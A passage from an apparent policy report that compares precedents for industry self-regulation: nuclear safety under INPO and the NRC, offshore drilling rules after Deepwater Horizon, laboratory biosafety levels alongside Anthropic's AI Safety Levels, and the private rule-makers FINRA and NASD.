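Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, and the NRC openly relies on it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Meanwhile, the NRC has been cutting back its own oversight at the White House's direction, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In February the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to approve a revised programme of routine inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) presents the revision as a gain in efficiency that follows from a 2024 statute.

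There is a case for the NRC relying on INPO and inspecting less. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025. But Davis-Besse's record also looked good before its problems were found, and INPO's influence at Peach Bottom came largely from the NRC's willingness to close the plant. If the NRC inspects less, INPO may become less effective too.

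The new reactor companies are a more immediate problem. Nine of them are taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, and Camacho found that only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join, possibly this year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO says it has agreements or early contacts with a dozen other companies, and that most of the leading firms are involved in some way.

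These firms have less reason than the old utilities to see themselves as hostages. Most have no operating plants to lose, and many of their designs are too small for the Price-Anderson pool, which covers reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The established utilities could still lose a great deal from an accident at a start-up's reactor, but they cannot make the start-up join INPO.

The training rule, which exists because Public Citizen went to court, applies to the newcomers once they seek an NRC licence to operate a plant, whether or not they join INPO. Under the NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft published for comment in July 2026, large conventional reactors can still comply through INPO accreditation. INPO has not yet developed an equivalent programme for advanced reactors, and the NRC would have to review and approve one before companies could rely on it. Until then,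 NRC staff will judge the newcomers' training programmes directly.

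## Offshore drilling: a voluntary practice made compulsory after Deepwater Horizon

In 1991, while OSHA was writing its process-safety rule for plants on land, the federal offshore drilling regulator suggested a similar approach for the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control beyond state waters. The oil industry asked to write its own safety practice and adopt it voluntarily. The regulator agreed and relied on that practice for 17 years. In October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers, the regulator made the whole practice compulsory by incorporating it by reference into its regulations.

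### The regulator agrees to wait

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that also collected the revenue from offshore leases. In 1989 it asked the Marine Board, an expert advisory group, to review its inspections. The Board found that operators could comply with the regulations without being safe. Also in 1989, an MMS task force recommended that the agency require every operator to have an approved safety management programme, according to the agency's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994).

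MMS published an outline of such a programme in July 1991 and asked for comments. Many commenters wanted it to wait while API, the oil industry's trade association, developed a voluntary standard. Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report* quotes a later finding that API itself asked for the delay. MMS then served on the API subcommittee that wrote Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), published in May 1993. RP 75 shared much with API's earlier text for plants on land, including hazard analysis, control of changes, training, maintenance and accident investigation. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs.

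In June 1994 MMS postponed any rule for two years to see how many companies adopted RP 75. If too few did, one option was to write RP 75 into its regulations. After two years MMS still had too little evidence that companies were using their plans in the field, so it extended the trial to 1997.

The Minerals Management Service's *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) then announced that the programme would stay voluntary as long as adoption across the industry was satisfactory. The agency had evidence from three annual surveys, interviews with 20 companies and its inspectors' observations. It accepted that some operators would not take part, but expected their safety records to suffer and planned to press them harder. It also kept the right to regulate later.

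### Uptake

In 1998, operators responsible for 98 percent of offshore production reported having a programme. By 2006 the figure had fallen to about 60 percent. In 2009 only 54 percent of operators had a programme, and some of those programmes covered only part of RP 75. These figures come from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule issued by the agency that replaced MMS after the blowout.

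The last two figures use different denominators, which matters because a few large companies can produce most of the oil. The fall between 1998 and 2006 is also less certain than it looks, because the only source the rule cites for it is the 1998 survey, which can't contain a 2006 figure. According to the rule, every high-activity operator already had a programme by 2010. That is hard to reconcile with a gap covering 40 percent of production in 2006, unless some companies had stopped reporting or had since adopted a programme. The better-supported conclusion is that many smaller operators never adopted the whole practice.

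None of these figures measures whether the practice prevented accidents. In *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (2006), MMS based its case for a rule on a study of 310 incidents in 2003 and 2004, in which 13 people died and 97 were injured. The agency linked 159 incidents to operating procedures, 124 to the condition of equipment, 20 to hazard analysis and 13 to the handling of changes. These counts don't show whether companies following RP 75 had fewer such failures, which would require a comparison with companies that did not follow it.

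### The rule of 2009

In 2006, MMS presented the public with three options: leave RP 75 voluntary, require the four elements from its incident study, or require a complete management system. In June 2009, it proposed requiring the four elements.

Most of the comments still favoured a voluntary programme. The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group, compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both would disrupt operations and be expensive to recover from. That September, BP America (2009) wrote that its own management system already included everything in the proposal, but that the company did not support "extensive, prescriptive regulations". It cited the industry's safety and environmental statistics as evidence that voluntary programmes worked.

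Those statistics were a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. BP had reported a drop of about 75 percent in injuries and spills since 1999, a period that included the Texas City explosion. Companies record many minor injuries each year, so they can see a trend, but a company can go decades without a catastrophic blowout even if it manages its wells badly. There were smaller warnings, as operators in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 losses of well control (uncontrolled flows of oil or gas) between 1996 and 2009.

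E&P's *Safety, Environmental Management System Requirements Change*, a trade article written before the rule was final, gave June 2010 as the expected date for the four-element version. The regulator was therefore already close to requiring part of RP 75 when the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

### After the blowout

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. More than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed in May, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which cemented the well.

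The final rule of 15 October 2010 required operators to follow all 13 sections of RP 75, including the general section on management's responsibilities. Some companies had argued that if a rule was unavoidable, it should cite RP 75, because a separate four-part rule would force them to rewrite programmes that already followed it. The agency also pointed to the federal law that requires agencies to use private standards where they can. Operators had a year from November 2010 to comply.

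The agency added several duties to API's text:

- Operators had to analyse the hazards of individual jobs as well as those of a whole facility. A facility analysis might ask what could cause a gas leak on a platform, while a job analysis would go through the steps of replacing one valve.
- They had to check that contractors had the skills and safe working practices for the job, although contractors did not need full programmes of their own.
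- They had to send audit results to the regulator and report injuries and hours worked every year.
- They had to complete a first audit within two years and later ones every three years, whereas RP 75 allowed four.

An operator that broke the rule could face a citation, a civil penalty or, for serious and pervasive failures, the loss of its right to operate offshore. The rule let companies use their own qualified staff as auditors. The agency estimated that a large operator would spend $1,665,000 a year maintaining its programme, including $15,000, or less than 1 percent, for audits. Many commenters thought the agency's original estimates were far too low.

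A second rule, published in April 2013, closed the gap on audits by requiring independent, accredited auditors. It also gave workers the authority to stop unsafe work, required employers to involve employees in the programme and made clear who had the final say on a rig.

### "Should" and "shall"

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that the new regime was an improvement but still inadequate for preventing major accidents. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed much of the inadequacy on RP 75, which API had written as advice, using "should" instead of "shall". BSI had solved the same problem in its security code by writing a separate Part 2. The offshore regulator instead made the advice compulsory and added requirements around it.

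Under RP 75, operators are supposed to reduce risks "where unacceptable", but they decide what is unacceptable. The Board preferred the British approach, in which a company must show the regulator that it has made risks as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose an operator estimates that a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout costing $20 billion, and that an extra test costing $500,000 would halve that chance. The test would reduce the expected loss by $10 million. Under RP 75 the operator could record the original risk as acceptable and skip the test, whereas under the British approach it would have to do the test or justify leaving it out.

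The Board also cited the regulator's own audit findings as evidence that a culture of minimal compliance persisted in the Gulf. This judgement is based on audits rather than measured accident risk, but it matches the Marine Board's earlier complaint, which a safety management programme was supposed to address. The audits have continued, and the regulator, now the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, has published an analysis of the fourth cycle, according to its *Latest SEMs News*.

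### An INPO for oil

The presidential commission also wanted the industry to police itself, as a supplement to stronger government oversight. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, used INPO as the model. Oil companies had reasons to cooperate similar to those of nuclear operators, since Macondo had hurt all of them and none could drill offshore without federal permission. They could easily afford to fund such a body.

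But as Petroleum News noted in its account of the report, the industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, so the model would need adapting. Oil companies compete for leases, unlike the regional monopolies that founded INPO. A single well may also involve an operator, a rig owner and a cementing company, each with its own management. Nine of the eleven men who died worked for Transocean, and inspecting BP alone would have missed much of what went wrong.

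The commission did not want API to run the new body. API had the technical expertise and wrote many of the industry's standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. It had opposed both a compulsory safety management rule and changes to incident reporting that would have helped the regulator spot risks. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every operator could already meet.

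This conflict affected the law because the government relied so heavily on privately written standards. By 2006 MMS's operating regulations cited 95 outside standards, so an API committee that settled for a weak standard could set a weak legal minimum without lobbying anyone. Where neither the industry nor the agency had written a rule, MMS had nothing to enforce. No meaningful federal regulation covered cement testing or the negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well stays sealed when the pressure inside it is reduced.

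API rejected the criticism. Its upstream director, Erik Milito, said the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, on API's site). API also said it was already developing a deepwater safety programme based on the nuclear and chemical industries' experience (National Geographic, 2011).

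In 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of its own organisation. There is a practical case for this, because API already had the engineers, committees and members that a new body would have needed years to build up. But the regulator later approved the Center to accredit the auditors that the 2013 rule required. API had therefore written the core text and housed the body that vetted the auditors, while operators hired and paid them. INPO also answers to industry executives, but a utility can't choose a different reviewer.

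It is hard to establish whether the Center has made drilling safer. A fair test would compare well-control incidents per well at member and non-member companies, but the same contractors may drill for both. The Chemical Safety Board's findings give little reason to think the Center had changed the industry's practices by 2016.

### Did the voluntary code delay regulation?

There is strong evidence that the voluntary approach delayed regulation. An MMS task force recommended a requirement in 1989, but the agency dropped its plans for a rule after the industry asked to try voluntary adoption first. The trial was supposed to last two years. MMS had said the practice would stay voluntary only if adoption was satisfactory, but it did not reopen the question until 2006 or propose a rule until 2009. OSHA's equivalent rule on land took effect in 1992 because Congress had ordered the agency to write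 it. MMS treated its decision as discretionary, so an industry promise was enough to postpone it.

The harm caused by the delay is much less clear. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain had required offshore operators to make a formal case for their safety since the early 1990s, following a platform explosion that killed 167 people. But the countries also differed in other ways, and ordinary workplace deaths are weak evidence about blowouts.

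Making RP 75 compulsory earlier probably would not have prevented Macondo either. BP said in 2009 that it already had all the elements of the proposed rule. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's risk assessment for the well covered problems such as a stuck pipe but not a blowout. An earlier rule might have helped, but only if inspectors had challenged that omission.

The 17 years of voluntary use can also be seen as having given the regulator a text that was ready to become law. RP 75 let the agency expand its proposal from four elements to the whole system without drafting one from scratch. Companies knew the document, and MMS had consulted in 2006 on requiring all of it. Experience had shown that large operators could follow it, but nobody had tested whether it reduced accidents.

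Adopting the existing text also saved little time. The offshore rule took 16 months from proposal to final text, while OSHA, which wrote its own text but could draw on API's guidance, took 19. Most of the offshore regulator's delay came before the proposal, when the industry text had been available for years.

Industry standards adopted into regulation also go out of date. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board criticised the regulator for relying on a document that API had not updated since 2004, although process-safety practice had advanced. The regulator still adopts industry standards. A rule described in Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) took effect in August 2026 and added newer ones on safety and production measurement to the offshore regulations.

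## Biosafety levels in laboratories

Scientists and public agencies wrote the rules for handling dangerous microbes with almost no industry involvement, whereas the offshore regulator took most of its safety rule from an association of the companies it regulated. In the United States, the four biosafety levels are still officially advisory. They gained force when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, attached related rules to its grants, and when Congress began regulating laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents. ISO later published a standard on managing laboratory risks, but it does not contain the levels.

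### The four levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a combination of working practices, equipment and building features. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. The safeguards in the table come from *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a page by the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), and the organisms come from St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*.

| Level | Example organism | Typical safeguards |
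|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Lab coats and gloves, a sink for washing hands, work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, self-closing doors, a ventilated cabinet for any step that could splash or create droplets |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All work in a cabinet, two interlocked doors, air that flows inward, medical checks on staff |
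| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | A separate building or sealed zone, a change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves |

Staff in some BSL-4 laboratories work through gloves built into sealed cabinets, while in others they wear full-body suits with their own air supply. ASPR reserves this level for diseases without a vaccine or treatment. Laboratories still handle Ebola at BSL-4, although American regulators approved a vaccine in 2019 and two antibody treatments in 2020 for its deadliest species.

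### The microbe and the room

Risk groups classify microbes, and biosafety levels describe how laboratories handle them. ASPR's *Risk Groups* gives the NIH definitions. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 covers serious or lethal diseases that may be treatable and that threaten the infected person more than the community. Risk Group 4 covers diseases that usually have no treatment and are a high danger to both the infected person and the community.

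A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level at which it is handled often match, but they don't have to. HIV belongs to Risk Group 3, yet ASPR notes that a laboratory may correctly decide to handle it at BSL-2. The procedure can matter as much as the microbe. The federal handbook on biosafety recommends BSL-3 for growing tuberculosis bacteria but accepts BSL-2 for work on patients' samples that does not release droplets into the air. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, calls the phrase "Level 3 organism" a category error and says it is usually a sign that someone has skipped the risk assessment.

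Public agencies publish risk groups for individual microbes. The scientist in charge of a project, the institution's biosafety staff and its biosafety committee then set the project's biosafety level together, after considering the microbe, the planned procedures and any available vaccines or treatments.

### From hazard lists to a federal handbook

Four studies together identified 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, according to the fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The researchers acknowledged that the true number was higher, since many laboratories did not report infections or look for mild ones.

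The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published a classification of microbes by hazard in 1969, and the 1974 edition tied the classes to increasing levels of containment. Federal agencies had not yet agreed on how many levels there should be. The National Cancer Institute used three, and a CDC safety manual listed 31 combinations of practices, equipment and facilities.

Recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms, raised a harder problem because its products had not infected anyone. In 1974, a National Academy of Sciences panel asked scientists to hold off on some of these experiments and proposed an international conference. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that they recommended matching each experiment's containment to its "perceived hypothetical risk".

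The Asilomar scientists proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment meant cabinets, airflow and sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using host organisms that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. They also wanted containment to start high and come down only when evidence justified it.

An NIH advisory committee met straight after the Asilomar conference and recommended using the conference's conclusions as interim rules. In June 1976, NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines. They set four grades of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which the National Library of Medicine describes as specially designed for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens. The Guidelines were stricter than what scientists had recommended at Asilomar, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a government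 notice on the Guidelines' environmental effects.

Companies had little chance to influence the text of the Guidelines. Robert Swanson and Herbert Boyer founded Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, only two months before publication.

In 1984 CDC and NIH published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a federal handbook that applied four biosafety levels to infectious microbes in general. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* still describes the book as advisory and not intended as a regulation, but recognises that some people may use it as one. More than 200 scientists and professionals contributed to that edition. The revision took about five years, based on the mid-2015 start date given by Potts, an official who worked on the book, in a presentation also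 titled *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*.

### How the advice gained force

NIH could attach conditions to its research funding, though it could not make law. At first the Guidelines bound only researchers whom NIH funded, so even scientists with grants from other federal agencies could ignore them. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH support for such research, including projects that NIH did not fund.

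The wider condition gives NIH a lot of leverage over research it doesn't fund. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year from NIH, and a foundation gives one of its laboratories $200,000 for a gene-editing project. If that laboratory ignores the Guidelines, the university could lose some of its NIH money, so its administrators have their own reason to police the laboratory.

A few places made the Guidelines binding regardless of who funded the research. In 1977, less than a year after the Guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that incorporated them by reference and required every laboratory in the city to follow them in recombinant DNA work.

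Each institution must also have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and can refuse them. The committee must have at least five members, at least two of them with no other connection to the institution. Members cannot vote on projects they take part in. Committees must now post the minutes of meetings held since 1 June 2025, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*, a summary by a training provider. These rules resemble the due-process requirements for standards bodies, but the institution appoints the committee that reviews its own scientists.

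After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress created a stronger obligation for a short list of microbes and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A 2002 law required laboratories to register with the government before possessing any of these "select agents". The Federal Select Agent Program inspects registered laboratories, including private ones, and unregistered possession is a crime. Each laboratory must write and follow a biosafety plan. Under the regulations, the laboratory *should* consider BMBL when writing the plan, so the biosafety levels influence these plans but are not strictly compulsory.

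Both routes leave some laboratory work uncovered. A university laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria falls outside the current Guidelines because nobody has altered the bacteria's genes, and outside the select agent regulations because the bacteria are not a select agent. BMBL recommends BSL-3 for this work, but neither set of rules requires it. A private company that takes no NIH money can do the same work, or most recombinant DNA work, without a biosafety committee unless a local law or a customer requires one.

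### The 2026 draft

NIH now proposes to close the first of these gaps. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones, at any institution that receives any NIH funding. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years. NIH could respond to violations by adding conditions to a grant or ending it, and violations could also affect future funding. Comments are open until 19 October 2026, and NIH (2026) plans to publish the final policy this fall. The draft only encourages companies without NIH money to comply.

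The draft also loosens some rules. According to NIH's comparison (2026), committees currently need NIH approval before lowering the containment level for any project. Under the draft, they could approve reductions themselves for Risk Group 2, but NIH would still decide the first request to lower containment for a microbe in Risk Groups 3 or 4. A single committee member could approve some kinds of lower-risk research.

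Institutions would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours and publish reports of all incidents. They could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national centre, and NIH would not use these for enforcement unless someone was infected or a microbe escaped. The reasoning is that people report more when they are not punished for it, which is also how the nuclear industry defends INPO's confidentiality. NIH's version has the advantage that the public would see reports of actual incidents.

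In a policy dated 20 July 2026, the government also banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that could make a microbe more transmissible. The policy moves away from lists of pathogens, so it can cover any biological agent whose modification carries such a risk. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), violators can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

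### A standard without the levels

Formal standardisation came late and by a different route. In 2008 a workshop under CEN, the European standards organisation, produced CWA 15793, an agreement on managing laboratory biorisk. It has less standing than a full European standard. Representatives of interested parties wrote and approved it. The second edition, *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), explains that CEN's national members endorsed the process but accept no responsibility for the technical content.

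A first attempt to turn the agreement into an international standard failed in May 2016, when ISO deleted the project for *Laboratory biorisk management system*, a draft whose scope copied the agreement's wording. A later project led to ISO 35001, which ISO published in November 2019. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* names the 2011 workshop agreement as the basis for that standard.

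ISO 35001 specifies a management system for biological risks, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. It adapts elements of ISO's occupational health and safety standard, according to *Managing biorisk* (2020), an article by the Estonian standards body EVS. An organisation must identify, assess, control and monitor its biological risks, but the standard does not assign tuberculosis to BSL-3 or specify how many doors a laboratory needs. Knowing that a laboratory is certified is therefore not enough to know how it contains its microbes.

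American biosafety rules were part of grant conditions and local law four decades before ISO published anything on the subject. Funders and legislators adopted them without a formal standards vote, probably because two federal health agencies backed them. A company's code would lack that authority, so a standards body would have more to add.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised the oversight of high-containment laboratories (BSL-3 and BSL-4) since at least 2009. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* summarises its findings that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had, and that federal oversight, where it existed, was "duplicative, fragmented, and dependent on self-policing". In 2013 GAO also found no national standards for designing, building and operating these laboratories,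 as Medical Xpress (2013) reported. BMBL describes features they should have, but its guidance is not mandatory.

Incidents at CDC, which helped to write the handbook, made the criticism more urgent. In June 2014 staff at a CDC BSL-3 laboratory prepared anthrax bacteria for colleagues in lower-level laboratories, using a method that may not have killed all the bacteria. This potentially exposed dozens of workers, though none fell ill. CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and shipped it to another government laboratory. CDC halted shipments of high-hazard material on 11 July, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The same month, a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

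The anthrax incident exposed a weakness that more safeguards in the BSL-3 room would not have fixed. BSL-3 protects people only if the microbe stays inside or is dead when it leaves, and CDC staff wrongly assumed it was dead. In 2016 GAO found that the Federal Select Agent Program had no consistent written criteria for handling such incidents, which risked uneven enforcement.

The programme also had a conflict of interest. CDC helps to run it while operating laboratories that the programme regulates, and GAO reported that some agencies could oversee their own laboratories. In 2017, The Scientist quoted GAO's conclusion that the programme, which then covered 276 laboratories, "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight". These findings are about how the government supervises laboratories, not how many infections the levels prevent. Nobody has a reliable count of laboratory infections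 or of the people doing the work, so a reliable infection rate can't be calculated.

The 2020 edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* stopped tying each risk group to a fixed laboratory level. It starts from core requirements for all laboratories and adds heightened measures where a risk assessment shows they are needed, with maximum containment for the most dangerous work. One reason for the change was that people had come to treat risk groups and laboratory levels as equivalent. A clinic that diagnoses tuberculosis in a poor country may also be safer with good habits and simple ventilation than with a BSL-3 facility it cannot afford to maintain.

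This approach relies more on local judgement, the part of the American system that GAO trusted least. A risk assessment can suit the work more closely than a fixed level, but it is hard for an outsider to challenge, whereas an inspector can easily check a fixed level. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar choice between rules and principles. NIH has not settled the question either, and in a 2026 request it asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents.

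### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) "modeled loosely" on the government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, and ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously. The policy left ASL-4 and above undefined.

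Each level is a conditional commitment, which Anthropic calls an "if-then structure". If a model shows a particular dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* also committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. The company later revised this commitment.

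Anthropic's first policy used one scale for both models and safeguards, so it could refer to an ASL-3 model and to ASL-3 safeguards. Biosafety uses two scales, and Lab Manager warns against confusing them. By 2025 Anthropic had separated the two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses ASL Standards to mean sets of technical and operational safeguards, and AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* describes capability thresholds that trigger the move to a stricter set. The thresholds correspond to risk groups and the standards to biosafety levels. But a laboratory tries to keep its microbes inside, while an AI company sells access to its models. Anthropic therefore needs safeguards for deployment as well as against theft, and biosafety levels offer no guidance on how to let the public use something dangerous.

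The evidence about hazards also differs. By the time BMBL appeared, scientists had thousands of recorded infections to learn from. Anthropic has to infer what a model could do from tests, which have their own limits, and it argues that new models, unlike cars, can acquire unexpected abilities.

Recombinant DNA in 1975 is a closer parallel to frontier AI than tuberculosis is, because scientists then were also classifying dangers that nobody had seen. Talbot (1983) still called the risks hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. By then NIH had relaxed the Guidelines, starting with a revision that took effect in January 1979.

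The Asilomar scientists began with high containment and lowered it as evidence of safety accumulated, whereas Anthropic raises its safeguards as evidence of danger accumulates. If testing is poor, the first approach leaves researchers with more containment than they need, while the second leaves a dangerous model with too little. Anthropic partly allowed for this in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But starting every new model at the strictest level would burden a company far more than delaying some experiments burdened university laboratories.

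Anthropic also has more control over how its models are classified than a laboratory has over how its pathogens are classified. A university cannot move tuberculosis to Risk Group 2 to save money, and its competitors use the same list. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, tests its models against them and can change them, and another developer may set a different threshold for a similar model. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

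Biosafety committees are only modestly independent, as GAO's complaints about self-policing suggest. But they include outsiders and must publish their minutes, and scientists cannot vote on their own experiments. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive decides the safety level of a model that the company intends to sell.

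## FINRA and NERC: private rule-makers under a public regulator

Private bodies write the rules for American stockbrokers and electric utilities, and federal agencies decide whether those rules stand. In biosafety, by contrast, public agencies wrote the rules and left institutions to apply them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

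FINRA and NERC both grew out of voluntary industry efforts, and both can now fine companies that do not want to belong. This is the strongest form of codification among the precedents. Nevada also gave legal force to future versions of the card companies' standard, but without requiring a state official to approve them.

### From a New Deal code to FINRA

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations write codes of fair competition, which became law once the president signed them. The investment bankers' association wrote one for firms that issued and sold securities, and President Roosevelt approved it that November. It had legal force for about 18 months, until the Supreme Court struck down the code-making part of the Act in May 1935, in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. The Court did so partly because Congress had given the president almost no standard for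 judging the codes industries sent him.

The investment bankers kept a committee going and looked for a firmer legal basis. Congress provided one in the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and discipline their members under its supervision. This time the law limited the associations' rules, which had to serve aims such as preventing fraud and protecting investors and could not fix minimum profits. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was organised in 1939 to regulate over-the-counter trading, which takes place outside the stock exchanges.

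Membership was officially voluntary, but few firms that sold new issues could afford to stay out, because the Act let NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. For example, if dealers could buy a new share at $19.50 and sell it to the public at $20, a member earned 50 cents a share, while an outsider had to pay $20 and earned nothing. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. In 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of its member firms and became FINRA.

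The route from voluntary code to compulsory membership therefore took 50 years, and economic pressure did much of the work before the law did.

### Rules and discipline

FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The money comes from industry fees.

FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. For other changes, the SEC publishes the text, takes comments and must approve the change if it is consistent with the securities laws. It normally has 45 days to decide but can extend this to about eight months. If it misses the final deadline, the change counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative, a power it has had in its present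 form since 1975.

A disciplinary case goes through several stages:

1. FINRA's staff investigate and file a complaint.
2. A panel hears the case. It usually has a hearing officer who works for FINRA and two members from the industry.
3. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry.
4. A firm or broker can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh.
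5. The last step is a federal appeals court.

FINRA can order fines and restitution, suspend people and bar them from the industry. It can also discipline people who never joined. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes the case of Eric Smith, who controlled a member firm but had never registered with FINRA. FINRA found that he had sold bonds to four investors with misleading documents, ordered him to repay $130,000 and barred him from working with any member. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court held that this was lawful because the statute covers people "associated with" a member. A trade association that relies on its membership contract has no such power over outsiders.

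### What the SEC found at NASD

NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Trading on Nasdaq depended on market makers, dealers who continuously offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, known as the spread, is a cost to investors.

Shares then traded in eighths of a dollar. Under an unwritten convention, if dealers' own spreads on a stock were 75 cents or more, they quoted it only in quarters, so the gap between the best buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents. Without the convention, the gap could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250, when the loss could have been $125.

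The SEC published the results of its investigation in August 1996. More than 80 percent of the domestic stocks it examined had followed the convention before May 1994. Dealers who offered narrower spreads sometimes got phone calls complaining about it, or found that others refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. But the SEC considered the practice harmful to investors with or without such an agreement.

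By 1990, NASD knew enough to investigate. That June, its trading committee discussed the convention, which one member called an "ethic", and decided that a trade association of the same traders should address it. In 1992, a senior NASD executive reported in a memorandum that dealers pressured anyone who narrowed spreads, and recommended that NASD protect the people being pressured. NASD's management received the memorandum but did not investigate.

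The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz made the pattern public in 1994. NASD responded with denials and paid for research to discredit their study. In one contract with an outside economist, it kept the right to prevent publication of the results for $1,000 because, according to an internal memorandum, "poor results" might bring bad publicity.

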